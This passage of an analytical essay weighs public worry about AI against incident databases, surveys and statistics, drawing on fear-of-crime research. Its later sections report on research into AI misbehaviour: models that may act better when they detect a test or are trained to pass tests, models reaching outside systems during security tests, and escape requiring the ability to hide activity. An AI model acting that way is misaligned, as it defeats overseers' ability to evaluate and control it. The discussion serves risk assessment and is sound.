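Li and colleagues found a very different pattern in their earlier study of 499 real incidents, drawn from the two curated databases. They attributed 198 incidents at least partly to malicious use, 86 to problematic data collection and only 56 to false information. Most incidents harmed people or organisations that hadn't been using the system, such as the subject of a fake pornographic image. Users watch for mistakes in the answers they get, but may give little thought to what a stranger could do to them with the same tool.

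The survey's design partly explains the contrast. Most scenarios asked participants to imagine themselves as the user, which made them less likely to think of a criminal. When the scenario described the failure, participants tended to rate harmful or improper uses as more likely than other failures, so they could consider a danger likely even if they hadn't thought of it themselves. The sample was also unusually familiar with the technology. About 85 percent had used ChatGPT, compared with 34 percent of American adults in a Pew Research Center survey.

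The 499 incidents also do not show which AI harms are most common in everyday life. A chatbot that invents a fact for a school essay won't make the news, while a deepfake of a finance director may. The participants could be right that false answers are the most frequent failure, and if so, the databases have missed most of them. The argument about unnoticed harm applies better to data collection than to false answers, because people may never find out that their photographs were used to train a model.

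### What providers' data reveal

The companies that run chatbots can see problems that neither victims nor journalists report. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts* (Çelebi, 2025) reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15 percent is over a million people a week.

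These figures measure exposure, not how many people ChatGPT harmed. Many users may have been in distress before they opened it, and some may have received good advice. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It estimates how many conversations American users had with any chatbot about suicide or self-harm, then multiplies that number by the share of bad responses implied by OpenAI's tests. By this method, chatbots encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm in about 2.4 million conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The AI Incident Database had two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, and only six of the twelve were individual cases.

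The estimate of millions depends on several weak assumptions. It applies OpenAI's figures to every other company's chatbots, and for most of the period it assumes that 60 percent of responses were bad. That share comes from tests on especially difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in such tests don't represent ordinary traffic. If the true share were 6 percent, the 2024 figure would fall to 240,000. That is still far more than two, but it counts conversations in which a chatbot responded badly, a much broader category than the deaths and injuries that reach the news.

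Rare events are also hard to measure because even a low error rate can produce many false alarms. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 users are planning suicide. If OpenAI's system detects 80 of them and wrongly flags 0.07 percent of everyone else, it will flag about 150 people, or 0.15 percent, and nearly half of them will be false alarms. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to avoid missing too many real cases, and says that small changes in method can alter its figures considerably. Clinicians who judged whether the chatbot's responses were acceptable agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

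Even so, the company's data revealed a possible problem whose scale nobody could have inferred from a dozen database entries. Outsiders depend on what each company chooses to publish. Mengesha and colleagues noted that, as of May 2026, Google had released no comparable figure for its Gemini chatbot.

### How serious the unrecorded harm is

Sceptics can reply that the missing cases are mostly minor, since people have good reason to report a stolen car and to ignore an obscene message from a stranger. The Australian survey gives this view some support. Most victims lost no money in their latest incident, and only between 2.4 and 4.3 percent, depending on the type of crime, lost more than A$10,000 after recoveries. Many of those who didn't report said the incident wasn't serious or that they could deal with it themselves.

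A problem that victims can deal with may still be serious, and money is only one kind of loss. Voce and Morgan found that 58.8 percent of victims had suffered some practical, social, financial, legal or health-related harm. Online stalking and harassment scored highest of 17 forms of cybercrime on an index of harm. In about a third of cases the offender was a current or former partner or a family member, and in another third it was someone else the victim knew. Some victims of online abuse kept silent because they feared the person responsible, as also happens with violence at home.

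A harder objection is that anyone can claim a dark figure of any size. In the invented database, 31 entries imply about 1,000 victims if half of the cases pass each of the five steps, about 180 if 70 percent do, and nearly 13,000 if 30 percent do. All three assumptions sound reasonable, but the highest estimate is about 70 times the lowest. A company that wants to play down the problem and a campaigner who wants to make it look larger could therefore both use the same entries.

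Surveying victims narrows the range, but surveys can also be wrong. The Australian respondents described 434 reports to ReportCyber, about four for every hundred people. At that rate, the country's more than 20 million adults would make over 800,000 reports a year, but ReportCyber received about 84,700 in 2024–25. Some respondents may have remembered a complaint to their bank as an official report. The survey also drew on volunteers from online panels, which may include a higher proportion of victims than the general population. The first error would mean that official reporting is even rarer than the survey suggests, while the second would mean that the dark figure is smaller.

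## The view that stated worry is not a forecast of being harmed

A better count of unrecorded harm can show that people worry too much or too little about AI only if their worry is a kind of forecast of being harmed. Some criminologists doubt that fear of crime is such a forecast. A man who says he is "very worried" about burglary may be remembering nights when he lay awake listening for a break-in. Or he may mean that neighbours in his town no longer look out for each other and that the police have given up. A falling burglary rate might ease the first worry, but it wouldn't address the second.

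Jonathan Jackson argued in *Experience and expression* (2004) that survey answers can contain both experienced and expressive fear. Experienced fear is a summary of how often a person has felt afraid. People who report expressive fear are voicing unease about society rather than recalling times they felt afraid. In Jackson's study, people's sense of risk was related to their views of their neighbourhood and their wider social attitudes, as well as to how vulnerable they felt.

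In *Untangling the fear of crime*, a short article from the Centre for Crime and Justice Studies, Jackson, Emily Gray and Stephen Farrall later wrote that people become concerned about crime when they think those around them don't share their norms, and when they lose trust in one another and in whoever keeps order locally. They then associate this unease with a potential criminal and a place where something might happen. On this view, comparing worry with incident counts is partly a mistake, because someone expressing distrust hasn't made an estimate that a count could contradict.

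### Counting episodes of worry

The main evidence comes from a change in the wording of survey questions. The British Crime Survey, the victimisation survey for England and Wales, has included questions about worry since 1982. The standard form, "How worried are you about...?", measures intensity without specifying a period, so someone who worries every night can give the same answer as someone who hadn't thought about burglary until the interviewer mentioned it. Farrall, Jackson and Gray (2009), in *Social order and the fear of crime in contemporary times*, argue that such questions mix expressive worry with experienced worry.

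In 2003–04 the survey kept the old questions and added new ones about how often respondents had felt worried in the past year and how intense the last episode was. Gray, Jackson and Farrall (2008), in *Reassessing the fear of crime*, compared the two sets of answers, found that few people worried often, and concluded that the old wording exaggerates everyday fear. According to Jackson and Kuha (2014), in *Worry about crime in a cross-national context*, a substantial proportion of those who said they were "very" or "fairly" worried also said they had not worried once in the past twelve months.

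Suppose that 40 out of 100 people say they are worried about burglary, but 15 of them can't recall a single episode of worry in the past year, 20 recall between one and three, and 5 worry every week. A newspaper could truthfully report that 40 percent of people are worried about burglary, although only 5 percent worry about it every week.

People who recalled specific episodes of worry were more likely to live in poor, high-crime areas and had more experience of victimisation. In safer areas, worry was more often a diffuse anxiety that wasn't tied to particular episodes. Part of the mismatch between fear and risk may therefore come from how surveys ask about worry. If pollsters counted only recalled episodes, the people recorded as most worried would more closely resemble those most affected by crime.

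The European Social Survey put frequency questions to about 43,000 people in 23 countries in 2006. Interviewers asked how often, if at all, respondents worried about burglary and about violent crime. They asked anyone who worried at all whether it affected the quality of their life. Jackson and Kuha report these shares of all respondents:

| | Burglary | Violent crime |
|---|---|---|
| Never worry | 35% | 41% |
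| Worry just occasionally | 37% | 39% |
| Worry some of the time | 22% | 17% |
| Worry all or most of the time | 6% | 3% |
| Worry has some effect on quality of life | 24% | 25% |
| Worry has a serious effect on quality of life | 5% | 4% |

About two thirds of respondents worried about burglary at least occasionally, but only one in twenty said the worry seriously affected their lives. Either figure could appear in a report on "fear of crime".

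The countries with the least worry were mostly Nordic or Western European, and those with the most were in Eastern Europe and around the Mediterranean. Jackson and Kuha cite research suggesting that national differences in how safe people feel may depend less on crime than on how much security the welfare state provides. That would fit the expressive view, since people with little protection against illness or unemployment may feel less safe in general. But countries with generous welfare states also differ from others in many other ways, and a comparison of a few dozen countries can't easily isolate the effect of welfare.

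Frequency questions also have weaknesses. The European question specifies no period, so answering "just occasionally" may be another way of expressing unease. The British questions ask about the past year, but people probably forget many brief worries in that time. The criminologist Mike Hough raised a deeper problem in 2004, describing anxiety as "a rumbling state of unease, often partly submerged, sometimes fully surfacing". Someone in that state might report no episodes and still be unhappy. The British results show that most people who call themselves worried are seldom frightened, but not that their unease is trivial.

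### Useful and damaging worry

Even experienced worry isn't always a problem, because it can prompt people to protect themselves. Jackson and Gray (2010), in *Functional fear and public insecurities about crime*, used a survey in London to separate functional worry, which leads to useful precautions, from dysfunctional worry, which damages people's lives. The classification depends on a few things that a survey can ask anyone who says they are worried:

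- whether they take precautions against the crime;
- whether the precautions make them feel safer;
- whether the worry reduces the quality of their life;
- whether the precautions themselves reduce it.

Worry is functional if the person takes precautions, feels safer as a result, and neither the worry nor the precautions reduce their quality of life. About a quarter of the worried Londoners met all these conditions. *Functional and dysfunctional fear of COVID-19* (Solymosi, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) adapted the scheme from worry about crime to worry about catching the virus.

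It could be adapted to AI in the same way. A woman who has read about voice cloning might agree a password with her parents, to use if either of them phones to ask for money. If she then stops thinking about it, her worry has done her little harm. Her neighbour might read the same article, stop answering unknown numbers and miss a call from the hospital. Both could give the same answer to a poll that asked how worried they were, although only the neighbour needs help with the worry itself.

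However, the scheme relies on people's own judgement of their precautions, and people can feel safer without being safer. Someone who believes he can spot a deepfake by looking closely at the hands may wrongly feel well protected, and his worry would count as functional until he lost money.

### What AI worry goes with

If worry about AI is largely expressive, it should depend more on trust and political outlook than on contact with the technology. Surveys offer some support for a link with trust. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited, and whom they trusted to regulate it. In Greece, 62 percent of those mainly excited trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 30 percent of those mainly concerned.

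The two answers overlap, though. Someone who thinks AI is dangerous has a reason to doubt that anyone can regulate it well, so concern may cause the distrust. A better test would use a measure of trust unrelated to AI, such as trust in the courts or in one's neighbours.

Trust in AI regulators also varies with party support. In Germany, 43 percent of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 78 percent of other Germans. In the United States, which had a Republican president at the time, 54 percent of Republicans and 36 percent of Democrats trusted their own government to do so, according to the news site IT-Online's report on the same research. If worry about AI depends on this kind of trust, it could rise or fall after an election without any change in how dangerous AI systems are.

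The most detailed evidence on politics comes from Britain. For *Artificial intelligence*, a chapter of the British Social Attitudes report, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) asked people how beneficial and how concerning they found eight uses of AI. They subtracted concern from benefit to give each use a score between −3 and +3. The table compares the most left-wing third of respondents with the most right-wing third, and the most libertarian third with the most authoritarian.

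| Use of AI | Left | Right | Libertarian | Authoritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition in policing | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Deciding who can claim welfare benefits | −0.6 | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Mental health chatbots | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Driverless cars | −0.7 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Political views mattered most for AI that the state uses to police people or decide what they receive. Left and right didn't differ on driverless cars. The left's lower scores came mostly from greater concern. On mental health chatbots, for example, almost the same share of each group saw benefits (36 and 35 percent), but 68 percent of the left and 59 percent of the right were concerned.

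These patterns look expressive, since a person's opinion of the state doesn't change the error rate of a face-matching program. But the associations were fairly weak once Sippy and colleagues allowed for age, education, income, ethnicity and digital skills. They may not hold elsewhere, because research cited in the chapter suggests that American conservatives tend to see AI as risky.

Worry about AI is also related to people's experience with it. Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, surveyed 1,330 American adults in May 2024. Concern about AI was related to whether people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT, their trust in science, their gender and whether they thought new technology should wait until its effects were clearer. In Pew's international survey, heavy internet users were more likely to be enthusiastic about AI, according to Axios' *Americans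 lead the world in AI anxiety* (2025). The Australian survey of AI-enabled crime likewise found less worry among people who used several AI apps.

The evidence on loss of control is more limited. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of attitude surveys, lists it among the public's main concerns, along with job losses and invasions of privacy. The concern is therefore common, but the review doesn't show whether it explains people's worry better than their own experience of AI does.

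Distrust also doesn't lead everyone to want the same policy. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023. People who trusted AI companies were less likely to support slowing AI development or banning some systems, but people who trusted the government were more likely to. Someone who distrusts both may be very uneasy about AI and still not want the government to regulate it. In Britain, people on the left and right supported regulation equally despite their different views of the technology.

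Worry about AI is therefore correlated with trust and politics, but this evidence doesn't show that it is correlated more strongly with them than with contact with AI. The surveys measured general concern, trust or support for regulation, but didn't ask people to recall specific times they had worried. They can't show how much of the worry is expressive, because that requires asking the same people about both their general concern and the times they recall worrying.

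### An AI question in frequency form

The British survey's question about concern is a good candidate for rewriting, because many AI polls use the same format. It asks how concerned people are about a particular use of AI, such as facial recognition in policing, and offers the answers "very", "fairly", "not very" and "not at all". A version based on the British and European crime questions might run:

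1. In the past twelve months, have you ever felt worried that police facial recognition would wrongly identify you?
2. If so, about how many times have you felt this?
3. The last time, how worried did you feel: a little, fairly or very?
4. Does this worry have a serious effect, some effect or no real effect on the quality of your life?

Surveys should include both versions of the question, because the new one measures worry about a defined harm to the respondent and the original measures opinion of a policy. In the British survey, 39 percent of the public were concerned about police facial recognition. If only 3 percent could recall worrying about a false match, most of that concern would be a judgement about policing or privacy, and figures on wrongful arrests would do little to change it.

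A question about remembered worry would suit some AI harms better than others. A suspicious phone call can frighten someone at a moment they will remember. But if people recall few worries about street cameras that scan faces, that could mean either that they feel safe or that they don't notice the cameras.

### What expressive worry can reveal

Even worry without episodes may be a response to real conditions. In *Do Neighborhoods Generate Fear of Crime?*, Brunton-Smith and Sturgis (2011) used the British Crime Survey to separate possible influences on fear, and found that recorded crime and visible disorder each had their own effect. Residents who complained that their area was going downhill were often describing something a visitor could see.

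Concern about AI can be well founded in the same way. Among Black respondents to the British survey, 57 percent were concerned about police facial recognition, 18 points more than the public as a whole. Sippy and colleagues link this to research showing that such systems can be biased against ethnic minorities. A Black Londoner who has never felt anxious about a false match may still be right that she is more likely to experience one. Distrust of AI companies may also be a reasonable response to their behaviour, since they have officially responded to only a small fraction of the incidents that the AI Incident Database attributes to them.

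Calling worry "expressive" can also be a way of dismissing people. *Public Concern About Crime*, from the British think tank Civitas, complains that public concern is "disparagingly referred to as the 'fear' of crime" or as moral panic. It notes that the police recorded 3.3 million crimes in 1983 and, on a comparable basis, 4.8 million in the year to March 2003, and argues that people therefore had good reason to be concerned. Its own figures are less clear than that. Over the same period the British Crime Survey's estimate rose only from 11.9 million to 12.3 million, no more than population growth would produce, and comparing the two end points leaves out the fall in crime after the mid-1990s. But the complaint about language is fair, because an official who calls a worry expressive can seem to have explained it while doing nothing about its cause.

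The idea also needs testing, because an analyst could otherwise call any worry that exceeds the incident count expressive, and no count could then show that people were mistaken. The crime research avoided this by asking separately about episodes of worry, neighbourhoods and experience of victimisation, so the answers could have contradicted the theory. If AI worry is mainly expressive, people who say they are very worried should recall few episodes of worry, and general distrust should predict their answers better than their own experience of AI harm. If they recall many episodes and have often been victims, the expressive explanation is wrong for them, even if they also strongly distrust the companies.

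## The view that past incidents cannot measure the dangers people have in mind

A criminologist who compares fear of burglary with the burglary rate can assume that next year's burglaries will resemble last year's. But much of the concern about AI is about things that haven't happened yet. People may fear that a future system will escape human control, or that a terrorist will use one to design a weapon. They may also fear a gradual change, such as the disappearance of jobs for beginners, that no one could log as an event. The incident databases contain no catastrophe on the scale they have in mind, but this doesn't show that they are wrong, just as eighty years without a nuclear attack don't show that nuclear weapons are safe.

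### Polls on human survival and the pace of AI

In September 2026, pollsters at Quinnipiac University asked American adults, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" In *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they report that 38 percent were very concerned and 35 percent somewhat concerned, a total of 73 percent. Another 14 percent were not so concerned and 11 percent not concerned at all.

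Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, takes this to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk to humanity's survival. They may, but the risk they have in mind could be tiny. The question gives no date, and someone can agree that something "could potentially" happen while thinking it very unlikely. A respondent who puts the chance at one in 500 might still be very concerned, because the outcome would be everyone's death. The 73 percent therefore measures general concern rather than perceived risk.

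A question closer to a forecast produced a much lower figure. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in May and June 2026, 27 percent said that humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). Only 6 percent of all voters named AI as one of their two top issues, so at least three-quarters of those who thought extinction likely did not name it. The title's "don't care" is too strong, because a voter who can name only two issues may put rent and health care first. But few people would do that if they expected to die soon. Some must think the danger is distant or that voting can't prevent it, and others may be expressing unease about AI without expecting extinction.

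Political differences also suggest that some of this concern is expressive, since liberals and conservatives face the same danger. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of American liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent in 2026, while the share of conservatives stayed almost level, at 45 and 44 percent.

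Many people also object to the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults in late September 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), while 27 percent said the pace was about right and 8 percent said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). A majority held this view even when people could answer "not sure". Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) shows that 63 percent thought so in February, when 16 percent chose that answer.

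However, someone who says AI is moving "too fast" hasn't named a harm, and may be thinking of deepfakes, their job or a nearby data centre. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52 percent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Much of the incident record already consists of human misuse of AI, although on a smaller scale than harm to humanity. Fear of unprecedented dangers can therefore explain only part of the gap between worry and recorded incidents.

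### What an empty record proves

An empty record does contain some information, and a short calculation shows how much. Let p be the chance of a catastrophe in any one year, and assume that it stays the same and that the years are independent of each other. The chance of getting through one year safely is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through n years is (1 − p)^n. By a common statistical convention, a value of p is too high to be credible if it would give such a clean record less than a 5 percent chance. The highest credible value is therefore the one for which

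(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For ten years, 0.05^(1/10) is about 0.74, so the annual risk p could be as high as 26 percent. At that risk, the chance of a decade without harm would still be about one in twenty.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest credible chance per year |
|---|---|
| 4 (roughly the time since ChatGPT's release) | 53% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

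These figures are upper limits, not estimates. A one-in-a-billion chance would also almost certainly produce ten years without such an event. The record therefore rules out only the most pessimistic views, and lowering the limit to 1 percent a year would take about three centuries without one.

By the same formula, a record with no cases is much more informative about common harms. If a survey of 3,000 randomly chosen people found nobody who had suffered a particular harm in the past year, then probably less than 0.1 percent of the population had suffered it.

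Counting conversations instead of years may not give a company this advantage. Three million conversations without a disaster would put the upper limit on the risk at about one in a million per conversation. If the service handled a billion conversations a year, that limit would still allow a thousand disasters a year. The conversations also aren't independent, because every copy of a model has the same flaws. If a particular request can trigger a dangerous failure and nobody has yet made it, the three million safe conversations provide very little evidence about that failure.

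### When the chance changes

A constant yearly chance is a convenient assumption, but a poor one for a technology whose abilities are growing. Suppose that the chance of a catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent and doubles every year. There would be about a 77 percent chance of no catastrophe in the first eight years, and the average yearly chance would be only about 3 percent. The chance would then rise to nearly 26 percent in the ninth year and 51 percent in the tenth. Someone who relied on the first eight years would greatly underestimate the risk in the next two.

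The change could also be more abrupt. A model that can't plan a complex cyberattack poses no risk of carrying one out, whatever its tendencies, so its clean record can't be used to predict the risk from a successor that can. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the AI company's own models, lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

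An outside review of that report illustrates the problem. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, considered whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims that their developers didn't intend. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. If they are right, the main reason for thinking the risk is low will weaken as the models become more capable.

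The chance could also fall. Early aircraft crashed far more often than modern ones, and anyone who projected the early rate forward would have greatly overestimated the later one. AI safeguards might likewise improve faster than the dangers grow. The record doesn't show whether the chance will rise or fall, because it comes from older systems and older safeguards.

### Slow harms without an incident

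Some feared harms may already be happening without producing incidents. In March 2026, 70 percent of Americans thought advances in AI were likely to reduce the number of job opportunities, according to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Suppose 1,000 firms each used to hire ten trainees a year, and AI lets each manage with nine. A thousand people a year then miss out on a first job, but no firm has dismissed anyone and a journalist would have no victim to interview. A victimisation survey would miss them too, because none of them knows they would otherwise have been hired.

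News coverage can discuss a danger even when it can't identify a specific case. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, cites an OECD study that found increasing coverage of labour-market disruption among AI incidents and hazards in the media. Xavier treats such coverage as an early warning, not a complete measure of harm.

Employment statistics would show the missing thousand jobs, but not the cause. Firms also hire less when interest rates rise or customers spend less. To isolate the effect of AI, economists would have to compare firms that adopted it with similar firms that didn't, and the firms that didn't might be losing business to those that did. This is a difficult but ordinary measurement problem, so worry about jobs is much easier to check than worry about extinction, even though the incident databases are of little use for either.

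### Evidence that could stand in for incidents

When a disaster has never happened, researchers can look for events that came close to one. Aviation authorities study near collisions because crashes often have the same causes. But to estimate risk from near misses, researchers need to know how often one becomes a disaster, and nobody knows that ratio for AI. Twenty near misses a year would imply a disaster about every five years if the ratio were one in 100, but only one every 500 years if it were one in 10,000.

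The number of near misses found also depends on how thoroughly people look for them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which models reached real outside systems during security tests. The company missed one of them in its first search.

Testers can also look for dangerous abilities before anyone suffers harm. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to quickly establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously tested had failed, and the tasks were too few and too easy to establish a limit. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but it had to rely partly on past trends and on information from Anthropic.

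Tests of how a model behaves have a different weakness. A model may behave better when it detects a test than it would in ordinary use, and Anthropic concedes that its models may detect tests more often than the company believes. Training can also teach a model to do well on the tests themselves. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is hard to tell whether this explains the good results companies report.

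Experts can combine such clues into a judgement. Cotra, who writes about AI risk, reports that a number of researchers and industry leaders now consider the risk of losing control of AI urgent enough to justify slowing its development. She also describes the science of that risk as in its infancy, with no settled methods of measurement, and thinks it is hard to set a confident limit on the risk even a few months ahead. Experts cannot learn from a series of past extinctions the way weather forecasters learn from their daily mistakes. Many of those best placed to judge also work for AI companies and have a financial interest in the answer.

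Outside reviewers can check a company's reasoning, but the company controls much of what they see and publish. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. The reviewers accepted that the risk was probably low but called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

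METR had much more access for its next assessment, which covered how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but the public saw less of the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence its reviewers had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but readers cannot check much of the reasoning.

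### Fears that no record can contradict

Sceptics can object that if no incident record can count against a fear, people can use it to justify anything. A believer can attribute every quiet year to luck and treat every incident as confirmation. A government could use the fear to justify mass surveillance of computer users, and a large company could use it to demand licences that its smaller rivals can't afford.

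Multiplying a small chance by an enormous harm makes the problem worse. A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people corresponds to 8,000 expected deaths, while a one-in-a-thousand chance corresponds to 8 million. These figures could justify very different policies, and nobody can tell from an empty record which is right.

A fear about the future can be testable, though there is good reason to reject one that its holders refuse to test. To escape human control, a system would probably need abilities such as working for long periods without help and hiding what it was doing. People who expect disaster can say which abilities will appear and by when, and can lose credibility if they are wrong. The warnings about deepfakes in the 2024 elections were tied to a date, so researchers could check them afterwards.

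People who want to wait for incidents before acting should also say how many incidents, and of what kind, would change their minds. If a harm can't be undone, waiting for the first clear incident might mean acting too late.

Xavier, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act early may lock in weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. He proposes deciding in advance what would trigger stricter controls. For example, a government might require an independent review once a certain pattern of incidents appeared or models passed a certain test. Legislators writing bills for models that don't yet exist could use such triggers to avoid relying on a single forecast.

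Xavier hasn't tested the proposal, and it depends on people being able to tell when a threshold has been crossed. Anthropic already has an early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. But even with extensive private data, the reviewers could say only that the models had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

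### Whether talk of catastrophe hides present harms

Some critics object that these fears draw attention away from people whom AI is harming now. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to such critics, quotes a *Nature* editorial that urged people to "[s]top talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If the critics are right, talk of extinction could widen the gap between worry and victimisation by making people overlook common harms.

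*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks one version of this argument into two steps: talk of extinction increases hype and investment in AI, and that increase distracts people from present harms. The paper argues that the first step is doubtful because the release of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the talk. It argues that the second can't be assumed either, since companies have reason to care about immediate harms that damage their brands.

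Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings about AI catastrophe distract individual readers from present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but didn't reduce their concern about present harms. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than about existential ones.

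This is good evidence against the idea that worrying about one kind of risk makes people worry less about another. But reading a few headlines in a survey is different from following the news for years. Participants could also express as much concern as they liked about both kinds of risk, whereas voters in Jain's poll could choose only two issues. A stricter test would ask participants to divide a fixed budget between present and future harms after reading the headlines.

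The two concerns may not always compete. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI can make other threats to humanity worse. If so, reducing those harms would also reduce the larger threats.

Institutions have limited staff and money, so they are less free than survey participants to care about everything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the headline experiments leave open whether talk of catastrophe affects funding and regulators' attention. A regulator with ten investigators can be concerned about both chatbot fraud and human extinction, but it has to decide how many investigators to assign to each.

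## Whether incident databases follow real harm

A regulator deciding how to divide its investigators could use incident databases to see which AI harms are common and which are growing, but only if the entries rise and fall with the harm itself. The completeness of the databases also bears on whether people fear more AI harm than occurs, since a low number of incidents supports that view only if few are missing. If common harms instead go unnoticed and unreported, the databases must be badly incomplete. For most AI harms, nobody has a full count to check the databases against, but California has one for the collisions of driverless test cars.

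### The California comparison

Companies that test autonomous vehicles on California's public roads must report collisions to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days and their vehicles' mileage every year, or face penalties. In April 2026 Abraham and colleagues compared these reports with the self-driving incidents in the AI Incident Database, most of which come from press coverage.

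The database had between zero and four incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions. A database that consistently undercounts could still show when collisions rise or fall, but the two series barely moved together. Their correlation was 0.123, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one, so changes in one series could account for only about 1.5 percent of the variation in the other. Newspapers may report a crash weeks after it happens, so the researchers also shifted the series against each other by up to six months. The strongest correlation, with the database two months behind, was 0.199, which was still not statistically significant.

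The researchers also tested whether the database could show how far a problem had developed. They borrowed from public health the idea that a harm passes through phases and defined six: no evidence, rare, rapidly expanding, endemic and unmitigated, endemic but mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A government might only monitor a rare harm but investigate a rapidly expanding one. The researchers assigned each month a phase twice, once from the database and once from the California reports, using the level and recent trend of each series. The two phases matched in 15.3 percent of months.

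Some matches happen by luck. Two forecasters who each predict rain on a random tenth of days will agree 82 percent of the time, mostly because both usually predict dry weather. A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means two classifications agree no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means they always agree. In the California test, the classifications agreed 15.3 percent of the time and chance agreement was 9.7 percent, so kappa was (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097), or 0.062.

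The phase test could not have found a match in 46 of the 85 months. The database had no incidents in those months, so the method automatically put them in the "no evidence" phase. The California series never entered that phase, because companies reported at least one collision every month. In the other 39 months, the two series matched 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. Kappa for those months alone would be roughly 0.15, which is better than for all 85 months but still poor.

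The paper's dates are also inconsistent. It says the comparison runs from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, but it also says it used 85 months, and its percentages fit 85. Either the start date is wrong or the comparison continued to January 2026, 11 months after the self-driving incident data end. If it continued to 2026, those 11 months would have no incidents only because nobody had collected them. Removing those months would raise kappa to only about 0.07, so this mistake wouldn't explain the poor agreement on phases. The correlation might also change, but the published figures aren't enough to work out by how much.

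A large source of collisions can disappear without a fall in the database's incident count. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended its operations in October 2023, after one of its cars had reportedly struck and dragged a pedestrian. Its collisions in the California reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the database, however, self-driving incidents were slightly more frequent in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, though the increase wasn't statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues attribute the increase to a surge in press coverage.

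The researchers also used the mileage reports to calculate a rate. Between December 2020 and November 2024, test vehicles drove 23.4 million miles in California and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The monthly rate appeared to fall by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month, or about 1.1 over the four years. But the p-value was 0.274, meaning that if the rate had no real trend, random variation would produce a slope at least this steep about 27 percent of the time. Abraham and colleagues suggest that more driving, not greater danger, accounts for the number of incidents. The data are consistent with that, but they don't show that driving became safer.

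The rate also divides incidents from several places by miles driven in California alone. Some of the 75 incidents in the full series don't belong in a count of driverless crashes, because they involved Teslas with a human supervising or, in one case, the navigation app Waze during a wildfire.

### In defence of the database

Sean McGregor, one of the paper's co-authors, introduced the database in 2021 to help prevent companies from repeating AI failures. An engineer can learn more from one crash in which a robotaxi drags a pedestrian than from twenty scraped bumpers. Newspapers have little reason to report the scrapes, and the database's editors have little reason to look for them. The comparison with California therefore tests the database on a task it wasn't designed for, although people often use it that way.

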